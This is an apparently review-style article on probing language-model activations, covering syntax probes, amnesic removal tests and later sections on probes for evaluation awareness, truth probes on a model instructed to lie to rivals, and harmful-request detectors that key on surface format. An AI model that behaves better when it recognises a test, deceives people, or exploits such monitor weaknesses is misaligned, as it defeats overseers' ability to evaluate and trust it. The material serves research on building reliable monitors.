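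Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested ones. That may be true, but nonsense can also lower accuracy. Maudslay and Cotterell's probes did worse on invented words. Those of Arps and colleagues lost some accuracy even on real words in implausible combinations, which were much harder for models to predict. The loss was greater in left-to-right models than in BERT-style ones, and for finding links than for naming their types. Surprisal in ordinary web text may not vary enough in the relevant way to reveal this weakness.

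A closer comparison with the 2022 study would test, at every layer, whether the Polar Probe identifies the subject of sentences such as "The onion made the chef cry".

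## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Even if a probe could identify the subject of "The onion made the chef cry" without relying on word meaning, the model might not use that information to predict the next word. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the vectors and seeing whether the output changes. They can also compare probe scores with the model's performance on a task that seems to need the information.

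### Properties the model didn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) gave an early warning in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence implies another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense couldn't help because it never varied. Yet a probe could tell past from present in new sentences about as well as when the training pairs had mixed tenses. For one type of model, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% in one case and 82.9% in the other, where guessing gives 50%.

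Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, and whether tense had varied again made almost no difference. In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained models to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance.

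These models were simpler than transformers, and the experiments tested only whether the training task needed the property, not whether a trained model relies on it.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing information from BERT. If a model uses a property for a task, removing it should make the model worse at the task.

If a probe reads the property along a direction $w$ of length 1, one can remove that direction from a vector $h$ with

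$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w.$$

Every vector then has the value zero along $w$, so a linear probe can't learn anything from that direction. Another probe may still predict the property from a different direction, so the researchers repeatedly trained a new probe and removed its direction, until a new probe did hardly better than always giving the most common label.

Any damage to a vector can make predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a second check, they added the correct labels back to the altered vectors and retrained the final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

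These are some of the results for BERT's last layer, in percentages:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

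A probe could find the start of a phrase fairly accurately, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across all six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the removal hurt performance.

However, BERT predicted words so accurately in this experiment because it could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions instead lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. BERT apparently does use phrase boundaries a little when it has to work out a missing word, so whether a model uses a property depends on what it is doing.

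The layer where a probe is most accurate may also not be the layer where the information matters most. When the word was hidden, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network.

### The main weakness of removal tests

This method removes far too much. Removing dependency labels took out 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, which left little for the model to use, regardless of what those directions represented.

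Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the properties. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property's own directions in two of the three cases. They then tried two narrower methods that removed only one direction per label, which for the 45 part-of-speech tags meant 45 directions instead of 765.

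The narrower methods still reduced a linear probe's accuracy to about 16%, close to the 13% it would get by always guessing the most common tag. But word prediction accuracy fell from 94% only to 65% with one method and 71% with the other. Removing 45 random directions left it at 94%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore confirm that removing part-of-speech information hurts BERT's predictions, but most of the damage in the original test came from removing other information.

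Even a narrow method can't separate features that usually go together. Suppose a noun's vector contains two numbers, one for its grammatical role and one for its word meaning. Each is +1 for "subject" and −1 for "object", and they agree for 88% of nouns. If there are equally many subjects and objects, the average vectors are

$$\mu_{\text{subject}} = (1,\ 0.76), \qquad \mu_{\text{object}} = (-1,\ -0.76).$$

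Mean projection, one of the narrower methods, would remove the direction between these averages. About 37% of that direction's squared length comes from word meaning, so if the model's predictions get worse after its removal, the model may have been using only word meaning.

Balancing the data would help here too. If half the subjects and half the objects have misleading meanings, the averages become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the method removes only grammatical role. But *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a set-up designed to be as favourable as possible, in which the trained probe still gave some weight to features other than the target.

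A probe's direction can include some information that the model uses and some that it mostly ignores. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, using a tool that breaks vectors into many separate features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output up to 27% of the time. The figure was 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe, and 1% for random features.

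A removal test can also miss information that the model does use. The methods above remove only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the rest. After Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on both completeness $C$ (how fully it changes the target) and selectivity $S$ (how well it leaves everything else alone), using their harmonic mean:

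$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

Doing nothing is perfectly selective, but its completeness is zero, so $R$ is zero as well.

Some newer results suggest that models do use what probes find. In *H-Probes* (2026), removing the directions that encoded distances in a hierarchy lowered a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on grade-school maths problems by 5.5 points. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by 2.75 points, so about half of the drop might have come from removing directions of any kind. Removing the directions for depth lowered the score by 3.0 points, hardly more than removing random ones did.

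Models can also differ in whether they use what a probe can read. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link concepts to broader categories. In two Llama models, these links could be decoded fairly well, and the directions also controlled word predictions fairly well. In Qwen3 14B, the links could often be decoded reasonably well, but the directions controlled word predictions only weakly.

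### Do better syntax probes mean better grammar?

If probe scores measured the syntactic knowledge that models use, models with higher scores should make better grammatical judgements. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets covering 13 areas of English grammar. Each test set has 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

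The researchers trained three probes to recover grammatical trees: the structural probe, a variant of it, and one that predicts which word each word depends on. They first subtracted each word's static embedding from its vector to reduce the influence of word meaning.

A model might do well on both the probes and BLiMP only because its vectors are better overall. The researchers therefore trained a control probe to recover distances between the static vectors of words with the same part of speech. This task depends on the quality of the vectors but shouldn't require syntax.

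None of the syntax probes predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The structural probe's scores accounted for about 5% of the variation between models, which could easily be chance, and the probe for dependencies between words accounted for none. With only 32 models, though, a correlation has to be at least about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so a weaker relationship could have gone undetected.

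Of the 13 areas, only agreement between words such as *herself* and the nouns they refer to had a significant relationship with any syntax probe. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this relationship is spurious, because the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which is just as surprising. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain the agreement result, which remained significant after they accounted for the control probe.

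Whole-tree scores are averages, and most links in a tree have little to do with the grammatical choice being tested. To choose between *aggravate* and *aggravates*, a model must identify *prints* as the subject, but it doesn't need the link between *every* and *vase*. The researchers therefore also checked the crucial link alone in four difficult test sets. In three of them, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only about 40% to 60% of pairs.

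This is weaker evidence against the probe than it looks, because agreement depends heavily on how often the probe and the model are each right. Suppose the probe finds the link in 95% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 50%. They can agree on at most 55% of sentences, even if the model never chooses correctly when the probe misses the link. A more informative test would compare the model's accuracy when the probe finds the link with its accuracy when the probe doesn't.

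The researchers made a similar comparison for whole-tree scores. There were only 8 test sets, out of 67, in which at least five models had significantly higher tree scores on sentences from pairs they judged correctly. The study shows that one shouldn't use a syntax probe's score to predict how well a model will do on a grammar test. But because the researchers never changed the vectors, we can't conclude that models make grammatical choices without using syntax.

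Probes trained on grammaticality itself can separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than the model's probabilities do. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe outperformed the model's probabilities on three English benchmarks. Its scores correlated only weakly with the model's probabilities (rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP).

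*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) found a less consistent advantage across 25 models. On BLiMP pairs, the probe did up to 13 points worse than probabilities in small models, but up to 7 points better in larger ones. Li and Kim also checked whether the probe was just detecting likely sentences by training it on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points. This is a good test for a shortcut, because a probe that relied on likelihood would have learned the wrong rule.

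A language model may be using grammatical information even when a probe is more accurate than the model's probabilities. People often make mistakes like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", so a good language model should assign them some probability. A test that asks for a particular answer is therefore a clearer measure of whether the model uses what it encodes.

### "John promised Mary to leave"

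*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) uses such a test. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is supposed to leave, while in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Choosing the noun nearest to *leave* gives the right answer only for the first sentence, so nearness is a shortcut cue and the *promise* sentence is atypical.

They wrote 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half like the *tell* example and half like the *promise* example. In one task, they asked the model who was understood to leave and compared the probabilities of the two names. In the other, the model chose between two paraphrases. They also trained linear probes to predict the right noun from the vectors of the two nouns and the second verb. These are the shares of correct answers for three of the seven models:

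| Model and task | *Tell*: model | *Tell*: probe | *Promise*: model | *Promise*: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base, question | 0.375 | 0.917 | 0.708 | 0.931 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Base, paraphrase | 0.750 | 0.917 | 0.542 | 0.931 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, question | 0.583 | 0.847 | 0.250 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, paraphrase | 0.708 | 0.847 | 0.500 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct, question | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.792 | 1.000 |
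| Qwen3-14B Instruct, paraphrase | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 1.000 |

The largest gap is for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, which answered a quarter of the *promise* questions correctly, while a probe got 90% right. The much larger 14B model chose the right paraphrase for 58% of the *promise* sentences, compared with 100% for the probe. On *tell* paraphrases, the 14B model was nearly as accurate as the probe.

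Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who is leaving but tend to answer with the nearest noun. The 0.6B base model, in the first row, doesn't fit this explanation. It answered questions about *promise* sentences much more accurately than questions about *tell* sentences, but answering with the nearest noun would produce the opposite result.

### How much of the gap is real?

The comparison favours the probe because its score is the best over all layers and five combinations of input vectors. For Gemma-4 E4B, the best probe got 29 of the 48 sentences right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 10% of the time, so the best of many probes could easily do so by chance. Choosing the best probe can't explain scores of 90% or 100%, but it makes the smaller gaps hard to interpret.

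A more serious problem is that the main verb determines the answer, so a probe could learn to choose the first noun for *promised* and the second for *told*. The probe didn't receive the main verb's vector, but the vectors of later words can contain information about the verb, just as BERT's vectors contain information about neighbouring words.

Lu and colleagues tested this by training the probe without any sentences that used a given main verb, then testing it on those sentences. For Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, accuracy on *promise* sentences fell from 0.903 to 0.472, which is about chance. The same happened with the base version. For the 14B model, accuracy hardly changed (0.986 and 0.972). The 14B result is more impressive because all eight German *promise* sentences use the same verb, so leaving it out meant the probe had to rely on the other two languages for examples of this type.

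The largest gap in the study is therefore weak evidence that the small model encoded the answer but failed to use it, because the probe may only have recognised the verbs.

The 14B model's probe passes this test, and the model itself does better on the task than the paraphrase result suggests. Lu and colleagues also ran two versions of the task that averaged over both orders of the answer options, and the model got 94% and 96% of the *promise* sentences right, close to the probe's score. In another version, without this averaging, it got only 50% right. The model can evidently use the information, but whether it does depends on how the question is asked.

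Even the 14B probe may have learned something simpler than who is leaving. Verbs of commitment, such as *promise*, differ as a group from verbs of telling and asking, so a probe could classify a verb by its type even if that verb was not in its training data. A baseline trained on the main verb's static embedding would help test this. A stricter test would use pairs such as "John asked Mary to leave" and "John asked Mary to be allowed to leave", which have the same main verb and nouns, but Mary would leave in the first and John in the second.

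Pushing Qwen3-0.6B Instruct's vectors along the probe's direction didn't correct any of the 18 *promise* questions the model got wrong, as we would expect if the probe had mainly learned to recognise verbs. Copying in whole vectors from another sentence sometimes corrected the answer. This worked best at or near the probe's best layer in the two base models tested, but about ten layers later in the two instruction-tuned ones. The models therefore use something in these vectors, though apparently not the direction the probe found.

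### Why the probe succeeds where the model fails

In the study of subjects and objects, probes on early layers failed on atypical nouns. Here the probes do well on the atypical sentences, but the model often answers incorrectly.

The difference probably comes from the training data. Papadimitriou and her co-authors trained their probes on ordinary text, where word meaning usually gives the right role. Lu and colleagues' sentences were half *tell* and half *promise*, so a probe that always chose the nearest noun would have been right only 50% of the time, and training did not favor that shortcut. The language model's training did favor it, because the nearest noun is often the right answer in ordinary text.

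One could check this explanation by training the probe on *tell* and *promise* sentences in the proportions found in ordinary text. If *promise* sentences are rare there, the probe might start choosing the nearest noun too, even though the model's vectors would be the same.

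## Probes for truth and for evaluation awareness on inputs of unusual form

A probe that works on ordinary inputs may fail on unusual ones because it learned a shortcut, even though the model's vectors also encode the property it was meant to detect. Or the vectors may not encode the property for those inputs, in which case no probe could find it. A developer who wants to monitor a model with probes needs to know which explanation is correct, because better training data for the probe can help only in the first case.

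When a probe fails on unusual inputs, researchers can test whether it relied on a shortcut cue by retraining it on data in which the cue is wrong as often as it is right. The model stays frozen, so each input keeps the same vector. If the new probe succeeds on unusual inputs it hasn't seen, the vectors already contained the information and the first probe had relied on the cue. If the new probe also fails, the information may be missing, or it may take a different probe or more training data to find it. The new probe may also succeed for the wrong reason, because data that separate one cue from the label may introduce another.

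### Benchmark questions and chat messages

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass a safety evaluation and still behave badly with real users. Its output may not reveal that it has recognised a test, so researchers have looked for signs of recognition in its activation vectors, usually by training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from messages that people sent to a chatbot.

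Benchmark questions and chat messages also look different. Many benchmark questions have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, and few chat messages do. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether such probes detect the layout, using Llama 3.1 8B and four groups of prompts:

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | Chat requests that another model rewrote as benchmark questions |
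| Casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark about conversations | Chat requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations |

One linear probe learned from the usual contrast, benchmark questions against chat requests. Another learned from all four groups, so that format no longer gave the answer away. These are the shares of each group that the probes labelled "evaluation" at layer 24:

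| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | Chat requests | Rewritten chat requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe averages 99.4% accuracy on the two groups it was trained on. Its average over all four groups, weighted equally, is only 51%, because it gets nearly everything in the other two wrong. The probe trained on all four groups averages 98% across them.

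Devbunova checked several other explanations for the false alarms. The benchmark questions were originally longer than the chat requests, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova selected chat requests of matching length. Rewriting chat requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, produced almost no false alarms. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included an answer, but removing these answers raised the false-alarm rate from 55–70% to 94–95%. The choice of layer made almost no difference, with rates between 94.3% and 94.6% at the five layers reported, from 8 to 31.

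So the usual probe had learned to detect the layout. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context instead once the training data separate context from layout, but the dialogue lines make this hard to accept. Each line was only the first turn of a conversation, and nothing in one like "Excuse me, which bus goes to the museum?" suggests a test. It's therefore not clear that the usual probe was wrong to label such lines as ordinary use. The retrained probe's 100% on them can hardly come from the model recognising a test, and more likely comes from the style of scripted dialogue.

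The retrained probe may therefore have learned to recognise where the text came from. Everything labelled "ordinary use" started as a ShareGPT request, and rewriting a request changes its layout more than its topic. Devbunova rewrote only requests that suited one of the three benchmarks, which makes the topics more similar but not the same. A stricter test would hold out whole sources, so that the probe has to classify questions from a new benchmark and requests from a new collection of chats, each in both formats. The experiment also used only one model.

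### Later work on evaluation awareness

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused Devbunova's prompts and asked models directly whether each prompt was part of an evaluation. Across 32 runs with different models and settings, the best AUROC was 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. Llama 3.1 8B, which Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on the four groups. It recognised over 90% of the benchmark questions as evaluations but almost none of the rewritten chat requests as ordinary use.

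The model's own answers therefore follow the format, as the usual probe did. If Llama takes a multiple-choice layout as a sign of a test, a probe that flags a rewritten chat request is wrong about the request's source but correctly detects that the model treats it as a test. Evaluation awareness concerns whether the model treats a prompt as a test, so the prompt's source may be the wrong label for it.

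Nayan and colleagues also tested probes on the four groups in ten Gemma models. These probes were trained on a separate set of contrasting prompts. Their AUROC was 0.63 to 0.75 at each model's best layer, but only 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over all layers. Some of the apparent success must come from choosing the best of 25 to 47 layers after seeing the results.

The same study found a more striking result on 400 other prompts, taken from a benchmark of what models know about their own situation. When Nayan and colleagues rewrote these prompts, the share that Gemma 2 9B classified correctly fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that rewriting damages the model's answer but not its representation. However, the rewrites added the same text to every prompt, such as a request to answer in a certain format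 or a statement that the assistant is undergoing testing. Any difference in layout between the two classes therefore remained, and the probe could have kept using it.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993 on this set. Words such as *choices* indicated a test, and words such as *write* and *message* indicated a real request. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 may therefore have detected only vocabulary.

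Noël's main experiment concerned a popular kind of probe made, like Lu's probe for correct answers, by subtracting one average vector from another. In this case, one average comes from prompts that announce a test and the other from prompts that announce ordinary use. Because a test can be announced in many ways, Noël wrote six announcements of each kind and used all 36 combinations with exactly the same tasks.

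The choice of wording could reverse the conclusion about whether evaluation awareness increases with model size. In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 of the combinations and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed on this question, and Noël could reproduce both answers by changing the wording.

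Noël measured the trend across four models separately on two halves of the test prompts, and the results for the 36 combinations agreed closely (a reliability of 0.87). This suggests the trends weren't random, although a correlation over only four models is usually very weak evidence. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same wording and different tasks. Each direction was therefore very stable across tasks but mostly reflected the wording of its prompt.

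The scores were also easy to reach by chance. They measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5, in either direction, at whichever layer was best. Noël randomised which side of each pair counted as the test, which removes any information about evaluation from the direction. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. This is evidence against the measure, as Noël points out, and doesn't show that models fail to recognise tests.

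Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the same kind of probe on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built the probe's direction from 16 pairs of prompts that opened with phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". This improves on training with benchmark questions because the prompts in a pair differ in their opening phrases rather than in layout. But the test still compared chat messages with benchmark prompts, so the AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer could come from a direction that happens to respond to format.

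Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe's scores with how clearly each model's output showed that the model recognised a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. This seems to count against the probe, but it isn't conclusive, because at least 93.9% of the outputs showed no sign of recognition, and a probe is supposed to be useful when the model doesn't mention what it has recognised.

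A probe for evaluation awareness is hard to check without a label for each prompt that records whether the model took it for a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) used a model that provides such labels and found that none of ten linear probes predicted them reliably. One probe scored 0.931 on a single benchmark, but the first word of the prompt alone scored 0.973 there.

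### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth probes have a longer history. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a model's vectors. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these probes failed on negated versions of their own training statements. It is easy to see how that could happen:

| Statement | Do the names go together? | Is it true? |
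|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, a statement is true exactly when the names in it are associated. A probe trained only on statements like these can learn to detect either truth or association, and if it learns association, it will be wrong about every negated statement.

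As part of a larger study, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) revisited the problem by training new probes on negated statements. They found that nonlinear probes did as well on these as on the original statements, and concluded that the earlier failure came from the trained probe rather than the representation.

The result shows that a probe can tell true negated statements from false ones. It doesn't show that the vectors represent truth in a way that covers both affirmative and negated statements, because Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on one version of the data. Among the negated statements, association predicts truth as well as before, but in reverse, so a probe can get everything right by learning that "Paris" and "France" together mean "false". Training on all four rows together would make association useless on its own. A linear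 probe could then succeed only if the model had already combined association with negation, as in the earlier example of active and passive clauses.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, ran a test of this kind on a model that gives false answers. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could therefore detect either one, and neither its training data nor its accuracy on other conversations with allies would show which.

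With a rival, the two are always opposite. Any ranking that is good for one is equally bad for the other:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

In a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and, by the formula, 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe that Jayabahu trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on the same held-out vectors, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

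Reversing the first probe would also have given a nearly perfect score on rivals, but the reversed probe would be wrong about allies. The new probe was trained on true labels for both. It can't have used only the expected answer and the listener's identity, because the true value depends on how those two combine, and a linear probe can't combine them in that way.

The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, and the probe may have detected a copy of it. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to infer the value, but no model reliably deceived rivals in that version. The experiment therefore shows that a score near zero isn't evidence of missing information, but it provides little evidence about truths that a model has to infer or remember.

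Retraining a probe can also create differences in scores that don't reflect differences in the model's representation. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded instructions for the game and trained a new ally-only probe for each. The probes' AUROCs for the truth on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the representation. But a single probe, trained under another instruction and applied to all 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On the instruction where the retrained probe scored 0.080, this fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. The truth could therefore still be read from the vectors for that instruction, and the retrained probe had learned something else from ambiguous data.

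*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a similar improvement for models playing characters who assert falsehoods. An existing truth probe was close to chance on these characters. Reading the vector at the end of the model's turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, helped markedly. Probes did best after the researchers then added "forced-opposite" questions, in which the model has to give the opposite answer. Evidently, a probe can fail because of the position at which the vector is read, as well as because of what the probe learned.

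### Typos, translation and "brittle knowledge"

Haller and colleagues studied what happens to truth probes when the same facts appear in unfamiliar wording. They used ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of their four main datasets consists of simple true and false statements. The other three consist of multiple-choice questions, which they turned into statements by joining each question to one of its possible answers.

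They then altered the text in several ways:

- typos and stray punctuation, at increasing intensity
- negation
- an unusual word order like that of Yoda in *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish

For each version, they trained and tested new probes on the altered text, using the vector of the statement's final token. A poor score therefore couldn't come from applying a probe trained on one kind of text to another. They measured success by AUC (also called AUROC).

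Haller and colleagues measured how unexpected the text was by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. A model choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 20. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, they confirmed that high-perplexity statements contained word sequences that were rarer in those data.

Probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on the simple statements. The AUC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less expected. It also fell on the other datasets, and about as fast on questions the model could answer correctly in their original form. The AUC fell fastest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and hardly at all for Gemma 3 4B. Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is brittle, because it depends on superficial resemblance to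 the training text.

Retraining rules out one kind of probe failure, but the alterations may still have removed information. Changing a single letter turns *Iran* into *Iraq*, and heavier noise can make a name unreadable. Even a person who knows the facts would do worse on such statements.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the altered statements no longer shows what the original claimed. The probe gives half of these, at random, the score of a typical true statement and the other half the score of a typical false one. If the AUC on intact statements is $A$, the AUC on the whole set is

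$$(1-\varepsilon)A + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

If a fifth of the statements became unreadable, the AUC would fall from 0.96 to 0.87 even if the model's knowledge were robust. Having people judge the altered statements would give a fair ceiling for the AUC. One could also ask the model to restore the original text and count only the statements it restores correctly.

Translation is the hardest case for this objection. Machine translation usually preserves the facts in a simple statement. It hardly raised perplexity, yet it lowered the AUC more than that small rise would suggest. The model may connect a fact less firmly to French words than to English ones, which would be a real limit on its knowledge. But in that case, familiarity as measured by perplexity wouldn't fully explain the drop either.

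Haller and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each statement was true. On the simple statements, this method declined even faster than the probes in Llama 3.1 8B. The decline therefore isn't limited to probes, though unreadable statements would also hurt the model's answers. In the Llama 3.1 family, the direct answers became slightly more robust as the models grew, but the probes became less robust. If larger models had more brittle knowledge, we would expect their answers to become less robust too. A likelier cause is that the 70B model's vectors are twice as long as the 8B model's (8,192 numbers against 4,096), which gives a probe more ways to fit noise in the same training data.

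Where the probe reads the vector could also explain some of the decline. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that, in three models, an ordinary typo sharply changes the vector at the affected word, but most of the effect fades within about ten tokens. Many simple statements are so short that every word is close to the end, where Haller and colleagues read the vector. A typo could therefore change the probe's input without changing the knowledge stored in the model. Researchers could test this by adding the same neutral sentence after every statement and reading the vector there.

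Two studies of rewording seem to contradict each other. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a direction for honesty separated answers to the original questions with an AUC of at least 0.9997, but on reworded questions the AUC fell to 0.52–0.59 in all five architectures tested. Replacing some words with synonyms lowered the AUC about as much as translating a question into another language and back. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for correct answers still reached 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions.

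However, the rewordings were very different. *The Confidence Manifold* only added a phrase such as "Simply put" before the answer and left the answer itself unchanged. The collapse to near chance occurred when the researchers used a direction without retraining it, in models they had fine-tuned on incorrect answers. A synonym is unlikely to erase what a model knows, so this looks like a failure of the direction. Retraining it on several wordings of each question would show whether a more general direction exists.

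These results support the claim that truth is harder to decode from the last token of a statement when the statement is oddly written. They do not establish that the model's knowledge is brittle, because nobody has yet separated the model's contribution from the effects of damaged text and a badly placed probe.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

Probes that detect harmful requests often flag harmless questions written to sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found false-alarm rates of 40% to 80% on such questions.

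Wang and colleagues had trained these probes to separate everyday instructions from harmful requests, using models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on the same data, and mostly above 95%. On two collections of harmful requests from sources not used in training, the probes detected between 0% and 43%.

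To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a request for instructions on making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the requests to remove phrasing typical of the harmful collections while keeping their harmless meaning, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes therefore responded to sentence patterns as well as single words, much as Devbunova's probes responded to the layout of benchmark questions.

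Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the probes because the models seem able to classify the requests correctly. When asked directly, three models classified 96.5% to 100% of requests correctly. That comparison isn't quite fair, since those requests came from the ordinary collections, which a classifier that only counts words can mostly sort. To support this explanation, the models would have to do equally well on the questions about Python processes and bread.

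They also plotted the vectors in two dimensions and found that the harmful requests and their harmless versions clustered together. Such a plot shows only the directions in which the vectors vary most, so the clustering doesn't establish that the representation is at fault. The difference between a bomb and bread could lie along a direction in which the vectors vary less, and a probe could still read it well, just as a probe can read a sentence's roles when they account for only 2% of its vector's squared length.

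Retraining the probe would be more informative than either comparison. The training data would need harmless questions in the style of the harmful ones, labelled as harmless, and harmful requests in bland language. The test questions should come from new sources and use different alarming words, so that the probe can't succeed just by learning that *kill* is harmless when it appears with *Python*.
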